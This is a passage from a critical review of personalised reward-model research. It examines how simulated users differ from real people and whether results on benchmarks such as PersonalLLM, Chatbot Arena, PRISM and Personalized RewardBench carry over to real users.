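A score on these pairs is still hard to interpret, because a model that judges text badly gets about half of them right by chance. A score of 40% could mean some individual learning or just poor judgement. Testing two users from the same group who chose differently on the same pair removes this ambiguity. A model that has learned only the groups makes the same prediction for both users and gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% however well it judges text. A score reliably above 50% would mean that the model can tell members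 of a group apart.

Outscoring a model that is given only each user's type would be weaker evidence that a personalised model has learned individuals. CoPL outscored such a model, the group oracle, in the four-group test, even though users there differed only by type.

Choi and colleagues could run this test on their existing PersonalLLM users without retraining CoPL. For example, one user might have 95% of the weight on one reward model and 5% on a second, while another has 60% on the first and 40% on a third. Both belong to the same type, but under the earlier assumptions they would choose differently on about a fifth of the pairs.

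CoPL might well score close to 50%. On average, only about one of a user's 16 labels would contradict the choice of their most heavily weighted reward model, which leaves little evidence of what makes that user different. Repeating the test with 64 or 256 labels per user would show whether the limit is the data or the method. CoPL's score should rise with the extra labels if it can learn individual tastes, but will stay at 50% if it can only sort users into types.

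## How far simulated users resemble real people

A reward model that can tell simulated users apart might still fail with real people. A simulated user applies one rule, without mistakes, to pairs of responses that a researcher picked at random. Real people contradict themselves, change their minds and ask about whatever interests them. They may also agree with each other more than the simulations assume. Each of these differences can affect how well a method works, and some could change which method works best.

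### Inconsistent choices

VPL still beat the uniform model when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels it uses to infer a new user's taste, and the flips hurt its performance less when it had more labels. But they flipped labels only after training, so VPL had learned from perfectly consistent users.

This robustness is unsurprising with two opposed groups. Suppose a user labels eight pairs on which the groups disagree, and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. A model that goes with the majority of the labels, and guesses when they tie, finds the right group 93% of the time. With two labels, it does so 75% of the time. In the two-group test by Choi and colleagues, where the groups agree on about half of the eight pairs a user labels, the figure would be about 85%. Someone whose taste is a mixture of many qualities would be harder to place, because each label gives separate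 information and fewer other labels can correct a mistake.

Inconsistency also limits the accuracy that any model can reach. Suppose a person follows their usual preference with probability c each time they label a pair. If they label the same pair twice, the two answers match with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

and even a perfect model can expect to predict only a share c of their choices. If 80% of repeated answers match, c is about 0.89. If 70% match, c is about 0.82. A score of 65% on real users is therefore hard to interpret without repeated labels, since some of the errors belong to the users.

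PRISM participants rate responses from 1 to 100, so unreliable preferences can be partly filtered out. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, since a participant could easily have ordered them the other way. This gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the participants look more decisive than they are.

### Topics and changing tastes

In the CoPL tests, the pairs each user labels are chosen at random, so their topics are unrelated to the user. A real person who uses a chatbot mainly for programming will mostly label answers about code. Those labels might reveal a preference for short explanations of code but little about how the same person would like medical advice. If their next question is also about code, having most of their labels on that topic helps the model predict which answer they will prefer. Testing with random pairs could therefore make personalisation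 look either harder or easier than it is.

The reasons behind a real person's choice are also less clear. Ryan and colleagues distinguish preferences about content, such as opinions and values, from preferences about presentation, such as tone and formatting. A label alone doesn't show which kind determined the choice. For the simulated users on the Reddit summaries, by contrast, length explains every label.

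Simulated users also have fixed preferences. Zollo and colleagues suggest a future test in which preferences shift and the model has to balance stability against adaptation. They also warn of feedback loops, in which a chatbot's behaviour changes what its users want.

A change of taste differs from random noise because it shifts a user's labels in a consistent direction. Suppose a user prefers long answers in their first four labels and short ones in the next four. A model that ignores the order would infer that the user has no preference about length. One that gave recent labels more weight could detect the change. CoPL and PReF weight old and new labels equally, which does no harm in a simulation where users' tastes never change.

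### How much people agree

Chatbot Arena gives some indication of how much people's preferences overlap. After the filters removed pairs where five language models all agreed with the user or all disagreed, a uniform reward model trained by Ryan and colleagues correctly predicted 68% to 71% of the remaining choices. The uniform model scored 62% in the two-group UltraFeedback test. The two tests use different data and base models, but the Chatbot Arena result means that many pairs that divide language models don't divide people in the same way. The models may disagree because they can't reliably identify the better answer, while most people would recognise it.

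Written descriptions of the users support the same conclusion. SynthesizeMe produced a persona for each of 131 Chatbot Arena users, and Ryan and colleagues had a language model sort the personas into 13 overlapping themes. "Analytical Depth" applied to 93 personas and "Accuracy and Precision" to 73, while humour applied to only 8. On average, each persona had more than four themes, whereas a simulated user who judges only by honesty would have one.

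Some of this overlap may come from vague descriptions. As a check, GPT-4o-mini compared personas of PRISM participants with what the participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. The personas written by the largest model matched the statement of the participant they described 56% of the time, but they also matched a random participant's statement 46 to 47% of the time. Either many participants want similar things or the personas contain a lot that would suit almost anyone.

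### Playing a particular person

Role-play could produce more realistic users if a language model could predict a person's choices from a description of them. Ryan and colleagues tested this on PRISM by giving Llama models each participant's demographic details. With these details, the largest model's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.9%, while the smallest model's rose from 51.7% to 55.0%. The largest model reached 57.8% when given examples of the participant's earlier choices instead.

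These results are relevant to PReF's second population, in which GPT-4o chose on behalf of PRISM participants. Shenfeld and colleagues defend this by citing an earlier project, PERSONA, which they say showed a high correlation between such judgements and human preferences. GPT-4o also had more information, including participants' descriptions of their own values, and the filters in the other test had left pairs that language models find difficult. So the error rate in PReF's labels may be much lower than the Llama results suggest. It still needs to be measured, most naturally by comparing the labels with participants' real choices.

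So far, PReF's results on PRISM apply only to the participants as GPT-4o simulates them. In one comparison, responses based on ten labels beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time, while responses based on instructions the participants had written won 62% of the time. A language model judged the winners, so the participants might not have agreed.

People find it hard to choose for someone else too. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had nine evaluators decide which of two answers better suited an invented person, and discarded pairs on which the evaluators agreed too little. GPT-4.1 matched the evaluators on 80% of the remaining cases and about 70% of the hardest ones. These scores measure a model's agreement with other readers of a description, and a real person who fits that description might choose differently from all of them.

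### What the survey comparison measures

Zollo and colleagues used OpinionQA to compare their mixture users with real people. OpinionQA is a set of survey questions on subjects such as science, politics and romance, answered by a large and diverse group of Americans. One question asks whether men and women are basically similar or different in their hobbies and personal interests.

For each question, the Wasserstein distance measures how many answers would have to change, and by how much, to make two sets of answers match. The representativeness score is 1 minus this distance. The mixture users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They were also closer than those models to 59 of the 60 demographic groups in the study.

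When a question has two answers one unit apart, the distance is the difference in shares. If 60% of people and 44% of simulated users choose the first answer, the distance is 0.16 and the score is 0.84. Simulated users who answered at random would split 50–50 and score 0.90. They would beat 0.839 on every two-answer question of this kind where the human majority is smaller than 66%. Other questions have more than two answers, so this doesn't show how random answers would score on the whole survey, but the comparison needs that score as a baseline.

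The language models' scores make the baseline more important. Across the groups in the PersonalLLM paper's main comparison, ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored between 0.79 and 0.83, while the far more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Ada probably didn't model people better, because a model can do well on this measure by spreading its answers widely.

A perfect score of 1 also doesn't show that individual simulated users resemble real people, because the score compares the two populations one trait at a time. For example, half of real people might like formal, cautious answers and the other half casual, blunt ones, while half of the simulated users like formal, blunt answers and the other half casual, cautious ones. Both populations split evenly on formality and on bluntness, so the score is 1, but no simulated user has the same combination of preferences as any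 real person. A reward model that learned from this simulation to expect people who like formal answers to also like blunt ones would be wrong about everyone.

Learning a user's preferences from a few labels depends on how that user's choices relate to one another. A better comparison would be to ask each real person several questions and check whether the simulated users' answers are related in the same ways.

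### The comparison with ImageNet

Zollo and colleagues defend their simulated users as a useful test rather than a realistic one, and compare them to ImageNet. The test does share important difficulties with personalising a model for real people. Each user gives little information, most of the evidence has to come from other users, and the model must judge text that nobody has labelled.

But the analogy is weaker for the labels. Telling apart 120 breeds of dog may be an artificial task, but the photographs show real dogs, so a network that learns to recognise fur and ears can use this on other photographs. PersonalLLM's prompts and responses are realistic enough, but its simulated users' preferences come from ten reward models. A method could do well by learning how those models differ, which may have little to do with how people differ.

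ImageNet also earned its reputation because networks trained on it helped with other image tasks. A simulated preference benchmark needs similar evidence.

The defence is more convincing for ruling methods out. A method that can't recover a fixed taste from error-free labels will probably struggle with a changing taste and careless labels. But it might fail in simulation because it relies on information that the simulation leaves out. A real person's questions may reveal their profession or how much they already know, while the prompts that a simulated user happens to label reveal nothing about that user. A method that uses prompts to infer preferences would therefore look worse in simulation than it would with real people.

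### Accuracy on Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Ryan and colleagues provide the largest set of real-user results here. They tested several methods on filtered choices from both sources. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with two sizes of Llama. For SynthesizeMe, it shows the best-scoring version in each test.

| | Arena, 8 billion | Arena, 70 billion | PRISM, 8 billion | PRISM, 70 billion |
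|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Prompted model with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| VPL | 54.9 | not tested | 58.2 | not tested |
| PAL | 56.7 | not tested | 54.2 | not tested |
| Uniform reward model | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Reward model with written personas | 67.3 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

SynthesizeMe clearly helps a language model that has not been trained on these choices. It adds 3.4 points with the larger Llama on PRISM, and the 95% margins are about 1.2 points either way. The best version in that test used examples of the user's choices without a written persona, so the examples seem to matter more than the persona.

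Adding personas has almost no benefit once a reward model has trained on other people's choices. It changed the model's accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points, within the margins of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for prompted models.

VPL and PAL scored 6 to 13 points below the uniform reward model, but the uniform model was trained on the unfiltered data, which has about 23,000 training examples for Chatbot Arena. The filtered data has only 23 training users, who would have supplied roughly 230 labels if they were typical. If VPL and PAL learned only from those users, as the paper implies, the uniform model had about 100 times as much data. A developer who has all the data would do better to train a uniform model on it than to switch to VPL, but the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare when given the same data. Training a uniform model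 on only the filtered labels would allow that comparison.

P-GenRM scores 72.7% with three labels per user, about the same as the best result in the table, though its filtered version of Chatbot Arena may not contain the same pairs.

Another weakness of real data is that the models being tested may already have been trained on it. SynthesizeMe improved results in 12 of 14 further tests with other language models, and the two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% without user information and 66.4% with it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. If the answers were in a model's training data, information about the user can't add much. Researchers who suspect this can generate new simulated users, but collecting new choices from people is slow and expensive.

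### When a user profile helps

A language model wrote the responses in *Personalized RewardBench*. The response that meets the user's requirements counts as preferred, but no user chose between them. The table shows accuracy on lifestyle questions with and without a user profile.

| | 3 billion, no profile | 3 billion, profile | 8 billion, no profile | 8 billion, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 71.2 | 68.6 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
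| GPO | 65.1 | 67.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 70.5 |
| PAL | 56.9 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| SynthesizeMe | 70.1 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 58.7 |

Across lifestyle, arts and society questions, the profile improved 12 of 15 results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that a profile contains useful information but that models need a suitable way to use it. The standard reward model's score fell from 71% to 58% with a larger base model, which suggests that the scores also depend a good deal on the training set-up. According to the appendix, the standard model's "no profile" version also received some user context, which makes the results harder to interpret.

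The profile matters less than it might because the preferred responses are also better in general. Human annotators gave them average helpfulness scores of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred response 72 to 76% of the time with no information about the user, and 98 to 99% of the time when it saw both the profile and the user's actual requirements. A model that could infer those requirements would therefore be much more accurate than one that knew nothing about the user.

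*Personalized RewardBench* has only one question per user, so VPL and PAL have no earlier labels to learn from. The paper adapts both methods to read a profile in ordinary text instead, so its results don't test what they can infer from a few choices.

### A trial with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which people judged responses written for them. Each of 28 volunteers saw 30 prompts and chose between two responses to each. PReF learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices. For the last 15 prompts, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers didn't know that the second half was different. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

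Because PReF learned its base functions entirely from the 84 role-played users, the result is some of the best evidence that a model trained on simulated users can be useful to real ones. The benefit seems smaller for real people, though. If PReF's scores of 83% to 85% on the role-played users are win rates, its margin above 50% was about half as large for real people.

The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices, which suggests that the volunteers differed considerably. If the interval was calculated from the 28 individual win rates, those had a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with the 12 that chance alone would produce. PReF may have helped some volunteers a great deal and others not at all.

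The trial also did not control for general quality. The adapted responses may have been better for everyone, for example because most people prefer slightly shorter answers than GPT-4o gives. Showing each volunteer some responses adapted to a different volunteer would distinguish a general improvement from personalisation. If those responses also won 67% of the time, the individual weights would have contributed nothing.

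### A ranker without preference labels

A system with other information about its users may not need their preference labels. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a language model writes many candidate responses and a small network picks one. The network takes as input the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's profile and each candidate. It is trained to predict how much each candidate's wording overlaps with what the user wrote for the same prompt.

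Ma and colleagues report that this ranker matches personalised reward models trained on each user's labelled comparisons. Their test, which included VPL, used XRec, a dataset of explanations for why a recommended item suits a user. The ranker needs no preference labels, but it still has to be trained on the users' own writing.

The score also measures text overlap rather than which text a person would choose. Ma and colleagues argue that this suits personalisation, because individual style shows in the exact words, which measures of meaning ignore. That is reasonable if the aim is to write as the user would. But someone who writes blunt notes may still prefer to read friendly explanations, and a system that imitated their notes would score well but please them less than a friendlier one. Ma and colleagues also check their results with BLEU, which the ranker wasn't trained on, but BLEU measures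 shared wording too.

The result exposes a gap in the simulations. CoPL's simulated users have no writing or history apart from their labels, so they can't be used to test methods that learn from such material. One of these methods might perform best for a chatbot with years of stored conversations.

### Whether the best method in simulation is best for people

PReF's trial suggests that something learned from simulated users can help real ones. Ryan and colleagues mention a similar finding for FSPO, another method that adapts to a user from a few choices, where training on synthetic data helped with real users. But simulated benchmarks are mostly used to compare methods, which works only if the methods rank in roughly the same order when real people supply the labels.

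The ranking of VPL and PAL changes between datasets. On the role-played users, VPL beat PAL by about 20 points. On PRISM, it led by 1.5 points with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. On Chatbot Arena, PAL led by 4 and 2 points, though the margins of error there are nearly 6 points. How VPL compares with a standard reward model varies even more. VPL was 8 points ahead on CoPL's version of PersonalLLM but behind in all four of its tests on real people's choices, where it probably had much less training data.

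The ranking of methods can change even when the users stay the same. On the lifestyle questions in *Personalized RewardBench*, the standard model without a user profile beat VPL with a profile by 14 points on the smaller Llama but lost to it by 13 points on the larger one. If methods rank differently on real data than on simulated data, the difference may therefore be due more to the base model or the training than to the users.

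Choices made by real people may also not produce a useful ranking of reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* ranks six general reward models by their accuracy on several benchmarks, then compares these rankings with the quality of the responses each model selects from 16 candidates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.09 for the filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data and 0.26 for the new benchmark, which the paper presents as a clear improvement. With only six models, though, any correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be due to chance. The paper also judges the responses against the same kind of requirements that define the new benchmark's pairs, which could favour that benchmark.

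None of these studies establishes whether success on simulated users predicts success on real ones. For CoPL in particular it might not, because the method could lose much of its advantage when people write their own prompts and so rarely label the same responses.

An experiment to settle the question would test many methods on both simulated and real users, with the same base model, number of training labels and amount of tuning. It would need far more real labels than the 1,338 in the filtered Chatbot Arena data. Measuring an accuracy of about 60% to within one point takes roughly 9,200 independent test labels. The Chatbot Arena data is too small to detect a 2-point lead like CoPL's in the two-group test.

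The researchers could then make the simulation more realistic one step at a time, first adding mistakes, then letting users choose their topics, then removing the shared pairs. If a step brought the ranking of the methods closer to the ranking from real users, future simulations would need to include that change.
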